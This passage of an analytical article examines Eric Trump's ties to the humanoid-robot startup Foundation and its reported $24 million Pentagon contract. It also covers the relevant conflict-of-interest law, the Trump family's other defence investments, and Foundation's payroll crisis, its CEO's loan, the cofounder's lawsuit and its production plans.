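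In a letter dated 8 May, Garcia asked the Pentagon's inspector general, Platte Moring, to investigate contracts that affect the Trump family's finances. He also asked which contracts or agreements the department had with 12 companies, including Foundation. A full answer would show whether the $24 million contract exists. The letter is not evidence that it does, because Garcia's source was the Fox Business article.

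Garcia put the companies' loans, grants and awards since President Trump took office at more than $725 million. That total seems to include Foundation's whole $24 million, because the awards he cites add up to about $727 million with it and about $703 million without it. Most of the money is a $620 million Pentagon loan to Vulcan Elements, which makes rare-earth magnets.

Other Democratic requests dealt with the family's companies more generally. *Following Armed Services Committee Hearing, Warren Questions Hegseth* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, announced written questions to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 6 May. In August, Warren, Garcia and two other senators wrote to the inspector general after the Post found that 15 companies with investment from Trump's sons had received $3.2 billion in federal contracts, investments and loans. *Warren, Garcia, Blumenthal, Duckworth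 Urge DoD Watchdog to Investigate $3.2 Billion* (2026), also from Warren's office, quotes the president as saying that his children "have inside information" in "almost anything they do". Neither announcement mentions Foundation, and the president's remark does not show that Eric Trump had inside information about a robot contract.

By 21 November the inspector general was auditing awards to defence technology startups, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Audit Targets 'Improper Influence' Risks* (2026). Smith (2026), in *The Pentagon Has Flunked Nine Straight Audits*, also reported a new audit of defence deals. It is unclear from either report whether the audit covers Foundation. If the auditors choose companies by searching spending records for company names, they could miss Foundation, because its known contracts are in Boardwalk's name.

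An audit usually checks whether an office followed its procedures and whether those procedures are adequate. It is not a criminal investigation of Eric Trump, although auditors can refer suspected crimes to investigators.

Congress could get answers more directly. Public Trust Tracker's *$620M Pentagon loan to Vulcan Elements*, a log of official inquiries, records that House Republicans blocked a subpoena of Donald Trump Jr. in March. From 3 January 2027, committees led by the new majority can subpoena Foundation's contracts, shareholder list and agreement with Eric Trump, which together would answer most of the open questions about his role.

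### How the company and the government replied

Foundation's spokesperson said that Eric Trump had invested before he became an adviser, and that he and the company shared a vision of bringing manufacturing back to the United States. The earlier investment partly answers the suspicion that the company gave him a title to win a contract. But an investor also profits from contracts, so the possible conflict of interest would have begun when he invested.

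White House spokesperson Anna Kelly dismissed criticism of the Foundation deal as a partisan attack that Democrats had been making for a decade. The White House said there were "no conflicts of interest". Joel Valdez, the Pentagon's acting press secretary, said of the Trump sons' companies in general that "No company receives preferential treatment." He did not say whether Foundation had a contract.

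On Fox Business, Eric Trump cited the race with China to explain his involvement. When AP asked about possible conflicts at another company, the Trump Organization sent a statement, quoted in *New drone maker partly owned by Trump sons*, in which he said he was "incredibly proud to invest in companies I believe in". Both statements may be sincere, but a conflict of interest does not depend on bad motives, because someone who wants America to win the race can also make money from the contract.

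The Pentagon had earlier told Congress that it prevents conflicts by collecting and reviewing its employees' financial disclosure forms. Warren says this check does not address the problem she raised, and she has a good point. The forms can show that an official or the official's spouse owns shares in a bidder, but not that an official with no shares wants to please the president's son.

### What the law forbids

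The main criminal law on conflicts of interest, section 208 of title 18 of the United States Code, applies to officials in the executive branch. It forbids them to take a personal and substantial part in a particular matter, such as a contract, if they know they have a financial interest in it. An official's interests include those of a spouse, minor child or business partner, and of any outside organisation where the official works or is seeking a job. For instance, a Navy official whose husband owned shares in Foundation would normally have to stay out of a decision to hire the company.

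Eric Trump holds no federal office, so section 208 does not restrict his business. He is also an adult, in his forties, so the section does not count his investments as his father's. Section 202 excludes the president from the officials section 208 covers, so President Trump would not break section 208 even if he personally told the Navy to hire his son's company.

The executive branch's ethics regulations go somewhat further, requiring officials to step aside when a close relative represents a bidder and a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality, unless their agency authorises them to take part. But these rules also exclude the president, and the provision on relatives would not apply to an ordinary contracting officer, who is not related to the Trumps.

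The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, is more relevant to Foundation. It has long required officials to act with "complete impartiality and with preferential treatment for none". An officer who chose Foundation to please the White House would break that rule even without profiting from the choice. The usual remedies are administrative. A losing bidder can challenge the award, and the agency can cancel the contract or discipline the officer.

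Two criminal laws could apply to Eric Trump himself. The bribery statute bars anyone from corruptly offering an official something of value in return for an official act. The Procurement Integrity Act bars private citizens, as well as officials, from knowingly obtaining rivals' bids or the government's confidential evaluations before the government awards a contract. No one has published evidence that he did either.

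Congress is considering narrower reforms. In June 2026 Warren proposed barring the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital, which lends to and invests in companies, from buying shares in firms where the president's family has a stake. Her proposal would not affect a research contract like the one reported for Foundation.

### Influence, access and appearance

If Eric Trump phoned a Navy official to request a meeting for Pathak, that would normally be legal, although lobbying law might require him to register if he was paid and did it regularly. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that the brothers can legally use political connections to advocate for their companies. An investigator would need emails, calendars or visitor logs to show that he had provided this kind of access. eWeek reported that Foundation discussed armed robots with officials tied to President Trump in February 2026, around the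 time of Eric Trump's appointment, but it did not report who arranged the talks.

If the official then chose Foundation over a better bidder because of who had called, the choice would break the purchasing rules. Proof might come from evaluators' scores that changed after the call, or from a colleague who heard the official say so. If Eric Trump had also promised the official a job at Foundation in return for the contract, prosecutors could consider bribery charges, but they would have to prove the exchange.

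Showing an appearance of impropriety requires far less evidence. Nobody disputes that the president's son partly owns, advises and publicly promotes a company that wants military contracts. Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, told AP that officials "will feel pressure to use contract awards to enrich the president's family". She was speaking about the family's stakes in federal contractors generally, and called the practice corruption.

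Clark's argument is persuasive because the pressure she describes doesn't require anyone to contact an official directly. An official who has seen the Fox Business interview already knows who would be pleased by a contract for Foundation. But this pressure is very hard to measure, and some of these companies would win contracts regardless of who invested in them. A fair test would compare how the Pentagon treated Foundation with how it treated similar robot makers.

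Such a comparison is harder for SBIR Phase III awards because there may be no losing proposals for an auditor to examine. The Deep Dive called this route "legally routine, but politically combustible", which seems fair.

The evidence reported about the Vulcan loan is more specific than any reported about Foundation. ProPublica reported that Donald Trump Jr.'s venture capital firm had taken a stake in Vulcan about three months before the Pentagon announced the deal, and that Peter Navarro, a White House adviser, had initiated the loan. ProPublica described this as the first time anyone had directly linked a federal agency's award to White House intervention. Navarro called the story "Fake news on steroids". The account identifies an official and an action that investigators can check, but even if it is right, it does not show that Trump Jr. asked for the loan.

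### The dates of the awards

Most of the money traced to Foundation's subsidiary, Boardwalk, cannot have been a favour to Eric Trump. The Army gave Boardwalk the SupplyBot award in 2020, and Foundation bought Boardwalk in 2024, so the contracts it inherited date from before President Trump returned to office in January 2025. Wilkins attributes the whole $24 million to the purchase, but also presents the company's federal ties as hard to separate from Eric Trump's involvement. If the money did come with Boardwalk, it is poor evidence that his involvement helped.

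The charge is harder to judge for the Squadbot contract held by IHMC, a Florida research institute. The Navy signed it in August 2025, seven months into the president's second term and more than six months before TIME reported Eric Trump's new post. If he had already invested by then, he could have gained from any work that IHMC passed to Boardwalk, a Foundation subsidiary. But IHMC won the contract in open competition, and the federal record shows no subcontract for Boardwalk. The contract would also have been a very indirect way to enrich him, since it relied on IHMC choosing to hire Boardwalk.

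The main gap is that nobody has reported the dates of the three contracts that Foundation said came through IHMC, so any of them could be recent. If they are part of the $24 million, they are unlikely to be much later than Eric Trump's appointment, because TIME published that total in the same article that called him newly appointed.

Garcia's letter accuses the administration of repeatedly awarding contracts to companies "after they became affiliated with the President's sons", and uses Foundation as an example. The known dates do not support that example, but the mistake is understandable because Fox Business had reported that the company "recently secured" the contract while Eric Trump was promoting it. Common Dreams later dated the award to April. If the Pentagon made no new award that spring, no official could have steered one to Foundation. The complaint against Trump would then concern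 honesty rather than favouritism, because he would have helped promote a contract the company had not won.

Decisions made after Eric Trump's appointment deserve closer scrutiny. The Navy could extend Squadbot and add money, the Marine Corps could pay for breaching tests, or an agency could give Foundation a Phase III award. Trump's stake and post would be public knowledge by then. Pathak's pitch for the southern border also came after the appointment, but it has led to no known contract.

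The government can also help a company without buying from it, as with the July 2026 ban on imports of new foreign-made humanoids. There is no evidence that Eric Trump had a part in the ban, but a search limited to contracts would miss such benefits.

### The family's other defence companies

Eric Trump and Donald Trump Jr. have different investments, which critics sometimes confuse. Donald Trump Jr. has the larger role in defence, mostly through 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm that made him a partner shortly after the 2024 election. He shares in its profits but does not sit on the committee that chooses its investments.

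| Company | Main product | Family member | Reported Pentagon business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | Humanoid robots | Eric Trump, investor and adviser | $24 million, with no matching record |
| Powerus | Drones | Both brothers, investors | Air Force order in April 2026, value undisclosed |
| Unusual Machines | Drone parts | Donald Trump Jr., adviser | Army order for 3,500 motors and other parts in 2025 |
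| Vulcan Elements | Rare-earth magnets | Donald Trump Jr., through 1789 Capital | $620 million loan |
| Anduril | Drones and other weapons | Donald Trump Jr., through 1789 Capital | About $1.8 billion received since June 2025 |

Eric Trump has also invested in Xtend, an Israeli drone company, which is not among the 12 that Garcia listed.

Powerus fits the Democrats' accusation better than Foundation does. The company announced the brothers' backing in March 2026 and, on 30 April, its first contract to supply interceptor drones to the Pentagon. AP reported that Powerus planned to go public by merging with Aureus Greenway Holdings, a golf-course company that both brothers partly own. Powerus co-founder Brett Velicovich said there was no conflict and that the company's work had "nothing to do with politics".

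Common Dreams pointed out that neither Powerus nor Unusual Machines had won government contracts before the Trumps became involved. That is suggestive, but Powerus was only about a year old in March, so its lack of earlier contracts is not surprising. Investors also look for companies that are about to grow, so a contract soon after an investment may reflect either the investor's influence or a correct judgment about which firm would win.

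Combined totals have the same weakness. They show how much the family could gain from military spending, but not how much of that spending its name brought in. ABC News' *Trump sons' investments have won billions in Pentagon contracts since his election* (2026) counted more than $6 billion in active or promised contracts for defence companies after the sons had backed them. Much of that belongs to Anduril, which has held federal contracts since 2019 and would certainly have won more even without backing from Trump Jr.'s firm.

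The brothers also started an investment firm to buy stakes in American manufacturers, and a regulatory filing stated that it would target companies seeking federal grants. After AP asked the president's chief business lawyer about that wording, he filed a new version without it.

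## Missed payrolls, the loan to the chief executive and the cofounder's lawsuit

In the second half of 2026 Foundation struggled to pay its staff. On 14 November CNBC reported that the company had missed its 30 October payroll and that Pathak had borrowed $4.6 million from it and put the money towards a home. By early December Pathak had fired LeBlanc, LeBlanc had sued Pathak and the company, and Sethi, the third founder, had left. No court has ruled on LeBlanc's allegations.

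The missed payroll is weak evidence that Foundation never had a $24 million contract, because agencies usually pay for research as the contractor carries it out, and a firm can run out of cash between payments. Economy Media's *Eric Trump-Backed Robot Startup Foundation Misses Payroll, CNBC Says* (2026) reports a more helpful account from CNBC's sources, who said the contracts had come with the purchase of Boardwalk in late 2024. However, Boardwalk's own contracts are far too small to make up the total.

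### From a two-day delay to missed paydays

The first known shortfall came in August 2026, when employees were paid about two days late, after an existing investor provided a bridge loan, a short-term loan to cover costs until larger funding arrives. EconoTimes' *Foundation Employees Had Not Received Wages as of Nov. 14* (2026) gives the same account and adds that insiders said the company's cash reserves were dwindling. It probably draws on CNBC's report rather than confirming it independently.

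Foundation paid its staff on 15 October and then missed the next payday. On 8 November Pathak told employees by email that "this is a timing issue, not an existential one for the company", according to Reuters' *S. Korean firm plans $150 mil. lifeline for Eric Trump-backed robot maker* (2026).

Twelve days later the company told employees in a memo that their health cover had ended as of October. Faisal (2026) relays CNBC's account of the memo in *Eric Trump-Backed Humanoid Startup Foundation Loses Staff Health Benefits*. Foundation blamed Rippling, which administered its payroll and benefits. Rippling replied that it warns and then drops clients that cannot meet payroll and benefits obligations for several months. Foundation offered employees temporary cover for November under COBRA, a federal law that lets workers keep an employer's health plan by paying the premiums themselves, and promised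 to reimburse them. Workers who had gone without wages since mid-October would have had to pay the premiums upfront and rely on the company to repay them.

People familiar with the company also told CNBC anonymously that it had kept hiring during the crisis and had never fully paid some of the new workers. They alleged that human resources staff had threatened to fire anyone who filed a wage complaint with the state. California law forbids such threats.

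The company later paid a month of back wages. It then missed November's payroll for most workers, according to Faisal's (2026) *Robot-Soldier Startup Foundation Erupts in Founder Lawsuit as CEO Fires Co-Founder*, which summarises CNBC's report of 3 December and Business Insider's reading of LeBlanc's complaint.

### The house in Sausalito

Secondary reports disagree about the date of Pathak's loan. Economy Media puts it in 2024, but it was almost certainly made in 2025. Pathak told employees that he and the company had agreed to the loan in August 2025, and LeBlanc's side gives the same month. Property records show that a company with Pathak as its sole principal bought a home in Sausalito, near San Francisco, for $4.6 million in October 2025. The loan was for the same amount.

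American law generally bars companies listed on a stock exchange from lending to their executives, but private companies may do so. Directors with no stake in the loan would normally decide whether its terms were fair. But Pathak was Foundation's only director when he authorised the loan to himself, according to court documents described in Focal News' *Foundation Cofounder Sues SoMa Robotics Startup, Alleging Fraud and Unpaid Wages* (2026). He also owned most of the shares.

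Pathak called it a short-term loan. He told staff that he had put his own money into Foundation, that he drew only a nominal salary and that the loan "had no relationship to the current cash situation". The timing gives that last claim some support, because he took the loan a year before the first known shortfall. But in November 2026 LeBlanc was still pressing him to repay it, so at least part of it was apparently outstanding. Repayment would have eased the shortage, whatever its cause. If Foundation had 50 employees who each cost $15,000 a month, for example, $4.6 million would have covered their pay for about six months.

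LeBlanc alleges that Pathak did not disclose the loan to investors, but some outlets that followed CNBC's report wrote that existing investors knew about it. Both accounts could be partly true if Pathak told some investors and not others. Disclosure matters most to anyone who invested or lent money after August 2025, since a debt that large owed by the chief executive would affect the company's value.

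### LeBlanc's dismissal and his lawsuit

Pathak fired LeBlanc, Foundation's president, on 25 November. LeBlanc had wanted the loan repaid to relieve the cash shortage and says he asked the company's in-house lawyer for the paperwork. The dismissal letter accused him of "embezzlement, misappropriation or fraud" but did not identify an incident, Business Insider reported. LeBlanc denies the accusation.

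On 2 December LeBlanc sued Foundation and Pathak in Los Angeles County Superior Court, alleging wrongful termination, whistleblower retaliation, unpaid wages and defamation. In the complaint, he calls Pathak a "serial fraudster" and alleges that Pathak "treats Foundation's money as his own". His claims are untested, and he has money at stake, as he says his dismissal put his shares in the company at risk.

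Foundation said in a press release dated 7 December that it had dismissed LeBlanc for cause "following an internal investigation into documented conduct during his tenure", and that it was confident in its defence. The release did not describe the conduct or name the investigator. LeBlanc says he took his concerns about Pathak to the board, but according to CNBC, Pathak was still the only director when he fired LeBlanc.

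The retaliation claim will probably depend on why Pathak acted when he did. Under California's whistleblower law, LeBlanc must first show that his complaints contributed to the dismissal. Foundation would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. It would help the company considerably if the investigation began before LeBlanc asked about the loan, but a jury might well see it as a pretext if it began a day or two afterwards. Faisal's headline attributes the firing to the loan, but the cause is in dispute.

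On 30 November Foundation fired the four Los Angeles employees who had reported to LeBlanc. Pathak said the company was moving their work to its San Francisco headquarters. That could plausibly save money for a firm short of cash, but the firings came five days after LeBlanc's own dismissal, and the timing will invite suspicion. CNBC also reported Sethi's departure on 3 December. The reason is not known, and it need not mean that his firm, Tribe Capital, has given up on the company. In late November Tribe was still among the firms discussing a bridge loan.

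### The supplier and the engineer

LeBlanc alleges in the complaint that Foundation owes vendors and other creditors about $7 million. If that figure is right, Pathak could cover about two-thirds of the debt by repaying the company's loan in full.

Baro Studio, a South Korean manufacturer, sued Foundation in San Francisco in August, before LeBlanc went to court, for $1.25 million in unpaid manufacturing costs. Foundation had ordered $2.2 million of components from Baro in 2025 as part of a plan to build 100 robots. Baro's case is further along than LeBlanc's, because a judge has already issued a ruling in it.

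Brandon Shrewsbury, the former chief robotics engineer, says Foundation owes him $100,000 in severance and expenses. The company dismissed him without cause in December 2025, six weeks before his first stock options would have vested. In July he asked a San Francisco court to send his claim to arbitration. Court documents include a text message from February in which Foundation's former head of people told him that the payment was "still in his pending approval queue", referring to Pathak. The delay fits LeBlanc's account of a firm where payments waited for the chief executive's personal approval, but it does not show that the company was short of money by then.

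### Eleven million raised, three billion sought

Foundation's known funding is small for a company that planned to build thousands of robots. Reuters reported that the data firm PitchBook puts the total at $11 million, from investors including Tribe, Defined and Gaingels. American Banker reported the same total in August 2024, so PitchBook may have missed later funding. The Next Web reported a total of roughly $21 million. Pathak's loan equaled 42% of the smaller total or 22% of the larger.

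By January 2026 at the latest, Pathak was asking investors to value Foundation at $3 billion and to put in several hundred million dollars. The Next Web reported a target of $500 million at a valuation of more than $3 billion. If $3 billion was the valuation before the investment, $500 million would have bought about 14% of the shares.

Wilkins called Foundation "a $3.4 billion robot weapons company", but that was the valuation the company was asking for, and no investor is known to have bought shares at anything like that price. The request was less eccentric than the accounts make it look, because venture capitalists put a record $49.1 billion into defence technology in 2025, nearly double the previous year's total. But CNBC reported that prospective investors worried about the one-man board, which seems sensible given the loan.

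### Base Group's $150 million

Pathak is now counting on Base Group, a South Korean conglomerate. He told employees that it planned to invest $150 million and set up a joint venture with Foundation to supply aluminium for the robots and lithium for their batteries. He said Base's chairman, Kim Seong-jip, saw humanoids as the best answer to labour shortages across the group's businesses.

Base's spokesperson confirmed to Reuters only that it was considering an investment. Faisal (2026) noted in *South Korea's Base Group Prepares a $150 Million Lifeline* that neither side had disclosed terms, a valuation or a closing date. The investment would be more than 13 times the funding PitchBook recorded for Foundation. Pathak expected the money as early as December or January and was talking to three or four venture firms about a bridge loan to last until then. If Base withdrew, Foundation would have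 no obvious way to repay that loan.

The plan also renews questions about the Trump family. A Base subsidiary has imported wine from the Trump Winery since 2017, and Base hosted Eric Trump in Seoul in February 2026. Base paid $2 million to the president's holding company in 2025. Base and the Trump family say the payment concerned a golf course project, according to *Trump paid $2m by South Korean company facing trade investigation* (2026), a repost of a New York Times report. The Trump Organization announced a course near Seoul in August.

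Base is also the lead investor in Korea Aluminium, which has challenged American trade penalties. *Base Group faces scrutiny over Trump ties* (Kang, 2026) reported that Democratic senators were looking into whether the payment was connected to Base's efforts to win tariff relief. The Times found no evidence that the president or his family had intervened for Base or Korea Aluminium.

An investment in Foundation would be a third financial link, after the wine and the golf course, and would probably make Eric Trump's shares more valuable. That is a good reason to ask for the terms. If Base paid far more for its shares than other investors would, that would suggest it wanted something besides robots. Eric Trump's spokesperson told the Financial Times that he has "no involvement" in Foundation's management, strategic decisions or government contract work.

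### The plan for 50,000 robots

In spring 2026 The Next Web reported Foundation's production targets as 40 robots in 2025, 10,000 in 2026 and 50,000 by the end of 2027. The 50,000 figure is probably a running total, because the company had also spoken of making 40,000 robots a year by then. The Next Web called the planned growth a 250-fold increase, which is correct for the rise from 40 to 10,000, but the rise from 40 to 50,000 is 1,250-fold.

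Foundation now expects to start producing the MK-2 in early 2027, so nearly all of the 50,000 robots would have to be built that year, or about 4,200 a month. All the world's humanoid makers shipped roughly 5,300 a month in the third quarter of 2026. ARX Robotics, which makes much simpler ground robots, is increasing production towards 1,800 a year at a new British plant.

There is no reliable count of the robots Foundation has built. The highest figure, 150 in 20 months, comes from the title of an August podcast episode about the company. That would be seven or eight a month, so output would have to rise more than 500-fold. In September, Pathak spoke of about ten robots in service.

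Foundation leases the robots for $100,000 a year each. At that price, ten leases would bring in $1 million a year, 150 would bring in $15 million, and 50,000 would bring in $5 billion, more than a third of what the Pentagon requested for all its autonomous systems in fiscal 2026. A young company collecting $15 million a year in lease payments would probably not have missed payroll over a shortage this size, which suggests that Foundation earns little or nothing from most of its robots, however many exist.

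Leasing also makes rapid growth expensive. The Next Web reports that each robot costs about $150,000. If that is what Foundation spends to build one, the company has to find the cash in advance and then needs 18 months of lease payments to recover it, not counting repairs. The table applies the same two prices to each version of the plan.

| Plan | Robots | Average monthly output in 2027 | Lease income for a full year | Cost to build |
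|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target reported in spring 2026 | 50,000 | About 4,200 | $5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Founders' plan for larger premises | 5,000 | About 420 | $500 million | $750 million |
| November plan for "a few thousand", taken as 3,000 | 3,000 | 250 | $300 million | $450 million |

Foundation deserves credit for lowering its targets, but even the smallest is far more than it can afford. Base's $150 million would pay for 1,000 robots and leave nothing for wages or old debts. Mass production should lower the cost, and Foundation has mentioned a price under $20,000, but the Baro order shows that price is still far off. If the order's $2.2 million of components were meant for all 100 robots in the plan, those parts alone cost $22,000 a robot.

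### The new directors

Dmitriy Chebotarev and Richie Mathews had joined the board by the 7 December release. Chebotarev, who runs Vosht Capital, is Foundation's largest investor, according to the company. His investment may explain part of the gap between the $11 million and $21 million funding totals. Mathews, an executive at a company called Joy, will oversee finance and look for a permanent chief financial officer. He said the work would include rebuilding "confidence with our partners, vendors, and suppliers" and adding independent directors.

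That formally addresses the complaint about a one-man board, because two directors can outvote Pathak. But CNBC had reported that Pathak held most of the shares, and a majority shareholder can usually replace directors unless an agreement with investors prevents it. Five days after LeBlanc sued, Chebotarev also said the board was "unified in support" of Pathak. Publishing the loan's terms or making Pathak repay what he still owes would be better evidence of the board's independence.

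The release announced three special advisers on defence and governance but named only two. Matt Westbrook, a shareholder, spent 17 years in government. Brian Hibbeln was the first director of the Pentagon's Special Capabilities Office, and his knowledge of military buying could be useful. The company did not mention the $24 million, the missed payrolls or Eric Trump. It listed mines, ports, construction sites and production lines as places where the MK-2 could work, and Pathak said Foundation's purpose was to build "the best heavy industrial robots in the world". The company still included defence in its pitch, but its emphasis had moved back towards civilian customers, as in 2024.

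### Boardwalk's contracts if Foundation fails

Boardwalk is a legally separate company, so a bankruptcy at Foundation would not automatically end Boardwalk's research contracts. Foundation's shares in Boardwalk would be among the assets available to pay creditors, and another robotics firm could buy Boardwalk along with its contracts. If Boardwalk also went bankrupt, it would have to notify the contracting agencies.

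Losing engineers is the more immediate danger. It is unclear whether Boardwalk's staff have also gone unpaid. If they have, some will leave, and an agency can terminate a contract when the contractor stops making progress. But Boardwalk may have little unfinished work to lose, because at least two of its known projects ended before Foundation existed.

A rescue could cause different problems, over foreign ownership. At a $3 billion valuation, $150 million would buy Base about 5% of Foundation. If Foundation were worth only $150 million before the investment, the same sum would buy half. SBIR firms generally must be majority-owned and controlled by Americans, so a Korean takeover could make Boardwalk ineligible for new Phase I and II awards. The federal committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks could also examine a smaller stake, particularly if it gave Base a board seat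 or access to sensitive technology.

Reuters and Economy Media quote no Pentagon official on the crisis, but an agency worried about its research would probably write privately to Boardwalk first. The Navy is less exposed because it signed the Squadbot contract with IHMC, which could continue without Foundation. CNBC reported that the MK-1 was built on a Boardwalk robot called Alex. IHMC's winning entry in the Army's humanoid competition has the same name and probably comes from the same joint work, so that research may continue even if Foundation, which bought Boardwalk, fails.
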